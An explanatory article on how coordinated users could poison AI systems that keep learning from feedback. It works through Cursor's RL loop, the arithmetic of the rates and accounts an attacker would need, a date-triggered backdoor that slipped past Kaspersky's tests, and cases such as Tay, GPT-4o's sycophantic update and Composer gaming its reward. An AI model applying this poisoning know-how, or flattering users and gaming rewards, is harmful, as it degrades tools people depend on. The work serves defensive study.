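# Coordinated data poisoning of AI systems that keep learning from their users

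## How deployed systems learn from users, and what poisoning them means

Data poisoning is the practice of supplying training data chosen to make the resulting model behave badly. It cannot affect a model that is no longer being trained, but the operators of some AI systems keep training them after release on what users write, accept, reject and rate. This is called continual learning, and it lets anyone who can open an account contribute to the next version of the model, including people who want the system to fail. In a coordinated attack, many people or accounts follow one plan so that no single one stands out. The worry is old for this field, since users made Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive within a day of its release in 2016.

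How much harm such a group can do depends on the learning pipeline, the steps that lead from a user's interaction to a changed model. These steps are collection, labelling or scoring, filtering, training, checking and release. Few companies describe their pipelines in any detail, but Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, does.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

One of Cursor's models, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company began to train it on live use. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model so that behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates the post to 26 March 2026. Composer had previously done its RL in simulated coding environments, whose weak point was the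 simulated user. A company can simulate a computer fairly well, but a person who oversees the work and gets annoyed with it is much harder to simulate. Training on real users removes the error that comes from simulating them, and it lets Cursor release an improved Composer as often as every five hours.

At the start of each cycle, software in the editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model). One cycle gathers billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Users control nearly everything at this step, including what they ask, which code they have open, and how often they come back. They do not write the model's answers, but they can choose requests that make some answers likely. Jackson and colleagues mention no filter that removes suspicious users, though Cursor may still have one.

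Next, the pipeline turns reactions into rewards, which are numbers attached to what the model did. Cursor has not published Composer's full reward formula. Part of it depends on the edits the model makes, and the company judged the method by whether edits stayed in the codebase (up 2.28% in a comparison on live users) and whether users sent a dissatisfied follow-up (down 3.13%). For a simpler Cursor model there is a worked example. Tab predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that Tab should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

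0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%.

The same formula shows what a hostile user can do. Suppose a share ε of the people who see a certain kind of suggestion reject it whatever its quality. The acceptance rate in the training data drops from p to (1 − ε)p, so showing the suggestion pays only when p exceeds 0.25/(1 − ε). With ε at 1%, the bar moves from 25% to 25.25%, and nobody would notice. With ε at 50%, it doubles. At 75%, no suggestion is worth showing, however good. An attacker has no hope of supplying half of all Tab's traffic, but half of the traffic for one little-used programming language is another matter, because a model can learn separate habits for situations it can tell apart. (Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

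Then the weights change, the weights being the numbers inside the model that fix its behaviour. For Tab the rule is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ].

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward, π is the probability that a model with weights θ makes that suggestion, and J is the average reward that training tries to raise. Each observed suggestion pushes the weights towards making it more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, and the update averages all these pushes. Users never change the weights directly, but they determine whether each push makes a suggestion more or less likely.

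Averaging dilutes any one person's influence, and Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's live training is noisy enough to need large batches. Fast updates, however, help an attacker. The policy gradient rule holds only for suggestions from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version quickly and collect fresh reactions. For Tab, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. An attacker can therefore see the effect of a first attempt and adjust the second on the same day, while the company's staff have little time to review anything by hand.

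Before releasing an updated model, Cursor runs it on its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real-world software engineering, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. This release gate is the only step in the published account that users have no evident influence over. But it protects only what the tests cover, and a model that fails with a single obscure library could pass. A gate that compares each version only with the previous one can also miss gradual losses. A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 releases a week. A loss of 0.2% per release would count as noise in most test suites, but 33 such losses add up to about 6%. The remedy is an anchor, meaning trusted data or an earlier model that users cannot influence and that stays the same from version to version.

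Once the new checkpoint goes live, its behaviour shapes the data for the next round. If poisoning has trained Tab to suggest little in some language, honest users see and accept few suggestions in that language, which leaves little data to correct the model.

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users should be safer than learning in simulation. Models in training often find ways to earn reward without doing the work, and people trying to get a job done, unlike a benchmark, can object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is a fair point about models that game their reward, but learning from real users gives no protection against people who game the reward on purpose. A reward built from reactions measures what account holders register, which matches what users want only while the account holders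 are honest.

### Filters, memories and the other companies that learn from users

A system can learn from users by changing the weights of a large model, which is the hardest method to undo because every contribution is mixed into the same weights. An older method is to retrain a small filter or classifier. SpamBayes, a free spam filter, uses labelled mail to calculate how strongly each word indicates spam, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who attacked it in 2008, assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically on everyone's mail, for example weekly. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore contribute training data. But the training set consists of separate messages, so an administrator who finds the bad ones can delete them and retrain the filter.

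In the third way, the model's weights stay fixed and the system writes notes for its own later use. Cursor's Bugbot reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* announced in April 2026 that Bugbot would learn from feedback, and Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* explains how. Bugbot turns downvotes on its comments, replies to them and remarks by human reviewers into candidate rules. It checks these against incoming pull requests, activates a rule as evidence for it builds up, and disables an active rule that consistently draws negative reactions. Users had switched learning on in more than 110,000 repositories, which had produced more than 44,000 rules.

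A rule is text that the project's owners can read, edit or delete, so it is much easier to repair than weights. But while Composer averages over many users, a small project may see only a handful of reactions in a week. A few accounts could therefore supply most of the evidence for a rule, and Zhao does not say whose reactions count.

There is little public information about live learning outside Cursor. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that in February 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to the chatbot Grok and asked users for critical feedback. It is unclear whether or how that feedback reached the model. Ordinary weekly retraining would fit the promise equally well.

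It is also unclear whether Cursor still runs its five-hour loop. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the editor Grok Build in early December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). By November, the model menu on Cursor's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and no longer Composer. In *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), SpaceXAI credits the model's gains to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Composer's loop is best read as proof that a company can keep a model learning from its users at scale, as Cursor did in spring 2026.

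Slower learning from users is common. Since 24 April 2026 GitHub, the largest host of shared code, has trained on the inputs, outputs and code snippets of users of its Copilot assistant on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds that the data includes users' feedback, that GitHub may share it with its parent company Microsoft, and that in tests, data from Microsoft employees had already raised the rate at which users accept suggestions. By late 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also trained on consumer conversations with their chatbots, and let users opt out. A company that collects data for a later training run has weeks or months to inspect it, far longer than a five-hour loop allows.

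GitHub's policy exempts Business and Enterprise customers, so the training data comes from the plans that an attacker can join most easily, one of which is free. Opting out also raises the hostile share of the data, because honest users may opt out but attackers won't. If 1% of eligible users are hostile and half of the honest ones opt out, the hostile share rises to about 2%.

### Kinds of attack

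*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) sorts attacks on learning systems into eight classes using three independent two-way distinctions, and its vocabulary is still in use.

A causative attack influences training, while an exploratory attack looks for inputs on which the finished model fails, without changing the model. Rewording a spam message until it gets past a filter is exploratory. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules, is also exploratory. Data poisoning is causative, and its effects reach people who had no contact with the attacker. The distinction is somewhat less clear for a system that learns from its users, because an attacker's experiments on the finished model may also enter the next round of training.

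Barreno's second distinction is between integrity and availability attacks. For a spam filter, an integrity attack lets spam through and an availability attack blocks legitimate mail. The terms need a wider sense to cover systems such as coding assistants. An integrity attack makes the system misbehave in a way the attacker chose, such as writing a security hole into code that handles passwords, while it otherwise seems normal. An availability attack makes the system useless, either in general or for a whole class of legitimate uses. An integrity attack has to stay hidden from its victims, because it fails once they notice the bad behaviour. An availability attack succeeds when the victims notice and give up, so it only has to hide its cause from the operator until then.

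Attacks also differ in breadth. An indiscriminate attack degrades the system's performance as broadly as possible, while a targeted one affects a particular input or type of input. Nelson and colleagues give an example of a targeted availability attack that would be hard to notice, in which a company poisons a spam filter so that a customer never receives bids from the company's competitors.

All causative attacks require the adversary to control some of the training data, which Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption. In their version, the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always learned the email as spam. A user of Tab or Composer has more control, because they can influence both the situation (the code and the request) and the verdict on what the model did. The contamination assumption is easily met when a product trains on open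 sign-ups, since an attacker can simply create an account.

### What 1% looks like from the inside

The poisoning rate is the share of one update's training data that comes from the adversary. Even a rate that sounds small can take a lot of work to reach, and that work exposes an adversary acting alone.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. If one training step draws on two hours of traffic, that is about 33 million requests, and 1% of them is 333,000. This is an upper estimate, since collection takes up only part of the two hours and many requests lead to no suggestion. Split evenly, the work looks like this:

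| Accounts sharing the work | Requests per account in two hours | Share of the update per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333,000 (46 a second) | 1% |
| 100 | 3,330 (28 a minute) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 333 (3 a minute) | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 33 (one every 4 minutes) | 0.0001% |

An attacker who used a single account would exceed even the crudest volume limit. If the attacker spread the same requests across a thousand accounts, each account would look rather inactive compared with an ordinary programmer's, because Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor.

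Their verdicts need not look odd either. Suppose honest users accept 30% of suggestions, each independently of the last. The chance that an honest user rejects five in a row is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An account that rejects all five suggestions it sees for one library, and behaves normally everywhere else, is doing what about one honest user in six would do. The attack can't be found by checking accounts one at a time, only by comparing them and finding a group that agrees about that library more than chance would explain.

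The accounts may belong to real people who have agreed on a plan, or they may be Sybil accounts, which one party controls but presents as independent users. Defences such as fees, phone checks and identity documents make Sybil accounts expensive to create, but they don't stop a group of real people, who can meet all of these requirements.

### When a system is unusable, and when it should stop

"Unusable" should not mean "always wrong". A system is unusable when it has become so degraded that its users or its operator would do better without it. Say that a good answer saves v minutes, a bad one costs c minutes, and checking any answer takes k minutes. If a share q of the answers is good, the average benefit per answer is

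qv − (1 − q)c − k,

and this is positive only when q is greater than (c + k)/(v + c). For a coding assistant with v = 4, c = 6 and k = 1, the break-even point is 70%. Such an assistant is worth having at 80% and a waste of time at 65%, when it is still right about two times in three. An attacker who wants to drive users away has to push quality below the break-even point, which can be a short distance.

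Nelson and colleagues applied this kind of test to their spam filter, asking when "most users will gain no advantage from continued use". They also point out that a filter can become useless without making any definite mistakes, by labelling everything "unsure". A coding assistant can likewise become useless by learning to stay silent.

Operating bounds are the range of inputs, behaviour and error rates for which someone has checked and approved the system. To be useful, they must be numerical, with upper and lower limits on quantities such as the share of requests in each programming language, the share of requests that end in an edit, and the error rate on a fixed set of trusted tasks. A system is out of bounds as soon as one of these quantities leaves its range, even if the system still works well, as when a new programming language becomes popular and the model handles it. A system can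 also be within bounds but unusable for one group of users, because nobody measured what failed.

A halt is any automatic stop. There are four forms, in rough order of severity:

- Freezing learning, so that the current version goes on serving users but no longer changes. Any poison already in the weights stays there.
- Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. This discards honest improvements along with the damage, and if training then resumes on the same users, the damage may return.
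- Restricting service, for example by switching off the affected language or feature.
- Withdrawing the system altogether.

A halt gives an attacker who targets availability the result they want, at least for a while, so attackers can attack whatever triggers it.

### Why an innocent change can look like an attack

Drift is a change over time in the incoming data or in the model's behaviour, whatever the cause. Composer drifted without any attacker. Jackson and colleagues report that the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. Without intervention, the share of interactions that ended in an edit would have dropped steeply, but staff caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. A group of users who punished every risky edit could have produced the same trend in the edit rate.

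Even with good monitoring, poisoning can be impossible to distinguish from an honest change in what users need. If H is the usual pattern of interactions and rewards, and Q is the pattern that an attacker supplies at poisoning rate ε, the system receives the mixture (1 − ε)H + εQ. It receives the same mixture if nobody is attacking but a share ε of the interactions comes from honest people whose needs have changed and whose pattern happens to be Q. Perhaps a library has released a new version and they reject every suggestion written for the old one. Because the mixtures are identical, no statistical test on the interactions alone can tell the two situations apart. An operator needs information from outside the stream, such as who holds the accounts, whether the library changed, or how the updated model performs on an anchor.

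An operator can notice that a model has left its bounds without knowing why, but the right response depends on the cause. If the library has really changed, the system should learn from the rejections as fast as it can, because freezing it would leave users with outdated code. If the cause is an attack, every further update makes the problem worse.

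## What has happened to systems in public use

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a group poisoning a continually learning AI system until it became unusable. Several incidents come close. Hostile users caused Tay to be shut down, though perhaps not by poisoning what it learned. Spammers tried to poison Gmail's filter, but Google has not said whether any succeeded. Users' ratings helped make a version of ChatGPT worse in 2025, but OpenAI found no attacker behind them. In 2026, tens of thousands of people followed a campaign to corrupt chatbots, but its known success came through web pages, not through the feedback that models learn from.

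### Tay, March 2016

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, a chatbot designed to talk like a young American woman. Tay replied to people who tweeted at it, and Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist tweets. Microsoft's staff began deleting the worst of them and took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, which was too many for staff to read before they appeared.

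The day after Tay's launch, Microsoft blamed the failure on a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A day later Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He added that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft did not disclose what the vulnerability was, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) notes.

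Hostile users could have got an offensive tweet out of Tay without poisoning anything. They could tell it to repeat a sentence, from which it learned nothing, or write offensively and get a reply in the same tone, an effect that would end with the conversation. It was data poisoning only if Tay stored what they wrote and later drew on it in replies to other people.

Users dictated many of the tweets after finding that Tay would obey the words "repeat after me". But when someone asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up", which nobody had dictated. According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting its users and went on to produce offensive tweets of its own.

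That sequence fits two explanations. Tay may have been learning from its attackers, or the attackers may have grown bored with dictation and moved on to leading questions, which Tay answered from text it had absorbed before the launch. Telling the two apart would require asking Tay the same question from a new account before and after the attack, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. So although Tay is famous as an example of data poisoning, the evidence for that is thin, and it is unknown how much of the damage came from learning.

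On 30 March, less than a week after taking Tay offline, Microsoft staff put it back online by mistake while testing it. Tay tweeted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, until the company took it down again. Microsoft had said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. It never relaunched Tay, and that December it released a different chatbot, Zo.

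### False reports at Gmail and one-star ratings for CNN

The evidence of deliberate poisoning is much better for Gmail. Its users can report a message as spam or not spam, and Google trains its filter partly on those reports. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

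A simplified filter shows why spammers would bother. Suppose that a certain phrase has appeared in 10,000 messages that users called spam and 100 that they called legitimate. The filter then has good reason to treat the phrase as a sign of spam, since 99% of the messages containing it were spam. If the spammers add 10,000 false reports of "not spam", the figure drops to just under 50%, and the phrase tells the filter almost nothing. Ten thousand reports would be a tiny share of all the reports that Gmail receives, but they make up about half of what the filter knows about that phrase. (Gmail's real filter combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so fooling one part of it would not be enough.)

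People can only report messages they have received, so the spammers presumably controlled many mailboxes. They could have bought some of these instead of creating them all. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, and attributes their growth largely to the limits that websites place on each account. These limits were meant to slow attackers down, but they also gave attackers a reason to buy Sybil accounts in bulk.

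Bursztein does not say how many accounts took part, how long each attempt lasted or whether more spam reached anyone's inbox. He also does not say that Google stopped or rolled back the filter, though he recommends several countermeasures, such as capping how much any one user contributes to training. "At least four" counts only the attempts that Google noticed, and a group that sent in false reports slowly might not have shown up on the company's chart.

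The spammers' motive also differed from that of a group that wants a system to fail. They wanted particular messages to get through, which makes theirs an integrity attack in Barreno's terms. Spammers need people to keep using Gmail and trusting what lands in their inbox, so they would lose their audience if the filter became bad enough to drive users away.

Bursztein describes another case from 2017, in which the participants did want to do damage. A group of users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, tried to sink the CNN app in the rankings of Google's and Apple's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. They abused a feedback system, but no model was trained on their input, because star ratings feed into a score and a ranking. If an app has 50,000 ratings that average 4.0, another 5,000 one-star ratings bring the average down to about 3.7. A store that later identifies the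 false ratings can delete them and recalculate the average exactly, which an operator can't do with a model's weights.

The campaign suggests that a group with a grievance will make the effort without pay, and that each member only needs to do something the stores invite every user to do. Bursztein does not report how far the app's ranking fell or how quickly the stores reacted.

Attackers also abused feedback for other reasons, including revenge and harming a competitor. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post on how to "use Google" to get rid of a rival. Some attackers inflated the popularity of innocent people's content, to hide their own content or to get Google to penalise those people. An operator who finds a suspicious pattern in its feedback therefore can't assume that whoever benefits from it is responsible.

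### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw this as a risk to users' mental health.

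Unlike Cursor's Composer, ChatGPT did not learn continuously. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year since the model's launch. For each update, it combined several separately tested changes and trained the model by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how fresh its data was.

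Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, OpenAI believes, they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Say that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the candid answer earns more reward only when

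0.1(1 − w) > 0.3w,

which means when w is below 25%. At a weight of 20%, training favours candour. At 30% it favours flattery, although users' preferences are the same as before. Hostile ratings could tip the same balance. If a group of accounts managed to widen the gap in thumbs from 0.3 to 0.4, flattery would win at any weight above 20%.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B test.

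The A/B test was a weak safeguard here because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. OpenAI does not spell out this connection. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them. Poisoned ratings would have the same advantage if the attackers' accounts also took part in the test, since the attackers could both train the model and give it the high ratings that favor its release.

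The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and users' feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

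The rollback began about four days after the release began, which was fast for a company that updated its model every couple of months. A system on Cursor's five-hour cycle could have gone through 19 releases in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before.

It is unclear how much the ratings were to blame. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says that each of the changes "may have played a part". Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published such a test. Still, the episode makes it likely that ordinary ratings can push a widely used model in a harmful direction and past the company's checks without anyone intending it.

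### Activists who want chatbots to fail

By 2026 some people were openly trying to make AI systems worse. In January Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It tries to get corrupted text into the training data that AI companies collect with web crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically. An unnamed source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, but if it is true, the members may know a good deal about how those companies filter their data.

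A larger group gathered in r/poisonai, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, where people invent false stories in the hope that AI systems will pick them up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that the forum, which it calls r/poison, had gained 46,000 followers since its creation in January. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as feeding future systems bad material until they become less useful, which is an availability attack, at least in intention.

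The movement's best-known success came in June. Search Assist, which writes short answers to queries on the search engine DuckDuckGo, told users that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traces the error partly to r/poisonai, where Vance's death from rabies had become a popular fabrication, and partly to the AI's tendency to make false connections between sources. Futurism reported the error first, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It corrected the result and promised updates.

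Poisoned training data probably did not cause this answer, though several accounts of the incident call it data poisoning. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, seems to attribute the answer to poisoned training data. AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* records that the answer cited a fake news article next to an unrelated ABC News report, which suggests that Search Assist found the fake article on the web and summarised it. DuckDuckGo also relies on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, as Dellinger notes. The false story could have reached the answer without changing any of those models' weights, and the fault would disappear once the search stopped returning the fake page.

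One person can carry out this kind of trick alone. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through a web search, not through training. Google is unlikely to have collected the page, trained a new version of Gemini on it and released it within a day.

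Businesses use the same channel to make money. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers (people who experiment on their own bodies) to influence answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Like the Gmail spammers, these companies need the public to keep trusting the systems they manipulate.

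The activists' stated aim is therefore much better documented than any effect. They have caused at least one embarrassing answer, and perhaps others. But none of these reports includes a measurement of the harm to a chatbot, such as a comparison of accuracy between models trained with and without the activists' material. AdNews's headline goes well beyond that evidence when it uses the word "lobotomising". It may also be too early to tell, since text crawled one year may not affect a released model until the next.

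A movement of this size might do more damage through a product's own feedback, and it would have enough people to try. If all 46,000 followers of the forum used Cursor's Tab, they could supply 1% of its traffic for two hours with about seven requests each. If only 460 of them did, each would have to make six requests a minute, which is still unremarkable for Tab. Most followers are presumably not programmers, and many may follow the forum only for the jokes. To have much effect, the group would have to concentrate on something narrow, such as one uncommon programming language. There is no public evidence that the activists have tried this.

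### What the public record misses

Incidents like these are good evidence of what people want to do to AI systems and which channels they use. They also give some idea of how fast companies react to damage that is easy to see. The entry on the rabies story in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, is based on three news reports. Journalists are much more likely to write about a search engine that declares the president dead than about a coding assistant that has become slightly worse at one library, and the library's users may not notice the change either. A company would probably need far longer to discover a quiet attack than the 16 hours for Tay or the four days for ChatGPT.

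Companies also have little reason to publish what hostile users send them, although Meta released conversations from its chatbot BlenderBot 3. The lack of a confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has poisoned a system that learns from its users. It would be stronger evidence if many such systems existed and outsiders could inspect them.

The record is also a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. Bursztein counted attempts on Gmail but did not report their outcomes. The attack on Tay clearly succeeded, but nobody knows how many other chatbots have withstood similar attacks. Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese counterpart to Tay, had held more than 40 million conversations before Tay's launch, apparently without a major incident.

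A test by the security company Kaspersky shows how an attack could succeed without ever being recorded. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an experiment on DeepQuarantine, a model that holds back suspicious emails while the company updates its spam filters. The model learns from the technical headers of customers' mail and the verdict Kaspersky's anti-spam system gives each message. Kaspersky's researchers played an attacker who wants a rival company's mail quarantined. They added fake spam with headers resembling the rival's to the training data, then checked the model as they would before a release.

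Once the fake messages exceeded 5% of the training data, the model was very likely to quarantine the rival's genuine mail. Yet its precision (the share of its spam verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of all spam that it catches) hardly changed, so it could have passed the test and gone into service. One likely reason is that a single company's mail is a very small part of the total. Another is that the researchers had put the same proportion of fake messages into the test data, so the test counted the model as correct whenever it called one of them spam. The same would happen in practice if the training and test data came from the same stream of customers' mail.

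An attack on that scale would still be hard to hide. 5% of the 100 million training emails is 5 million messages, and Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably catch them. But when the researchers tied the fake messages to a particular date, so that the model would act against the rival only on that day, 0.1% (100,000 messages) was enough. They then set the date a year ahead, and none of their pre-release tests revealed anything wrong. The victim would discover such an attack only once the day arrived, and only if it worked out why its emails were going unanswered.

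## What can be proved about which attacks are survivable

Kaspersky's researchers found one attack that their tests missed. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including untried ones, but so far such proofs exist only for learners much simpler than a language model. For these learners, the outcome depends mainly on how much of the data the adversary supplies and how closely the learner has to follow real change.

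### A running average under attack

This illustrative example does not model any real product. A learner keeps a running average c of the numbers it receives. It accepts a new number x only if x lies within a distance r of c, and each accepted number moves the average by (x − c)/n, where n is 1,000. Honest users all submit 0. An adversary supplies a share p of the submissions and always submits c + r, the highest number the learner accepts.

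Each of the adversary's submissions pushes the average up by r/n, and each honest one pulls it down by c/n. The average settles where push and pull balance:

pr = (1 − p)c, so c = pr/(1 − p).

With r = 3, that is 0.33 at p = 0.1 and 2 at p = 0.4. At p = 0.4, the average reaches about 0.9 after 1,000 submissions and 1.9 after 5,000, and the filter accepts every submission.

When p is above 0.5, the balance point lies beyond r. Once the average passes 3, the filter rejects the honest zeros because they are too far away. Nothing then pulls the average back, so the adversary can raise it without limit.

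An honest majority is not always enough, because real users differ from each other. Suppose honest submissions are spread evenly between −2 and 2. When the average passes 1, the filter begins to reject the lowest of them, which makes their pull weaker than it would otherwise be. The pull still grows after that and peaks when the average is at 2. There the filter accepts three quarters of the honest submissions, which are on average 1.5 below that point, so the pull is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 for each honest submission. The adversary wins if 3p is greater than 1.125(1 − p), that is, if p is above about 27%.

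The operator could instead fix the filter around 0, accepting only numbers between −3 and 3. The adversary's best submission is then always 3, and the average settles at pr, which is 0.3 at p = 0.1 and 1.2 at p = 0.4. The average can never pass 3, even if the adversary supplies nearly all the submissions. But if honest users' needs drift to 5 over a year, the fixed filter ends up rejecting all their submissions and the system learns only from the adversary's, whereas a filter that moves with the average could have followed the drift.

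### Boiling the frog

Security researchers call this kind of gradual poisoning a "boiling frog" attack, after the story that a frog won't jump out of water heated slowly enough. They have studied it mostly in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything else.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested an attack on a detector with traffic data from Abilene, an American academic network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic, and the detector raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send extra, highly variable traffic along it. After retraining, the detector treats large swings on that route as normal. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained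 on clean data, but 24% after a week in which the attacker added 10% to the traffic on the route. When the attacker raised the volume more slowly, by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed half of the floods.

Letting the detector keep more patterns did not help. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then developed a defence for the same type of detector. By contrast, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) report in *Can't Boil This Frog* that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems are robust to poisoning even when they retrain online. This result is experimental, so a better attack could overturn it.

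*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives proofs for a detector that uses a running average in many dimensions. The detector turns each request to a web server into a point and accepts the request if the point lies within a radius r of the average of past points. The attacker drags the average towards an exploit (a request that breaks into the server) so that the detector will accept it. This is an integrity attack, but the same calculation also gives the distance an attacker could drag the average simply to ruin the detector.

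If the attacker supplies all the new data, memory matters a great deal. A detector that averages everything it has ever seen becomes harder to move as its history grows. After n clean points, dragging it by D radii takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) poisoned ones, a result that Kloft and Laskov credit to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. A detector that remembers only n points at a time needs just nD. For n = 1,000 the numbers are:

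| Distance dragged, in radii | Points needed if the detector remembers everything | Points needed if it remembers 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Giving a detector a long memory of past data does little to protect it from an attacker who needs to shift it only slightly. It also makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes in the data, and adapting to those changes is the reason for retraining it.

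Limiting the attacker's share of the data works better. With a share p, the attacker can move the average by at most p/(1 − p) radii in expectation, however long the attack lasts. This limit is the balance point from the example above. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, it is 0.053 radii, so an attack that needs a larger expected shift will fail.

Kloft and Laskov checked this against real web traffic and 20 types of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one exploit, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

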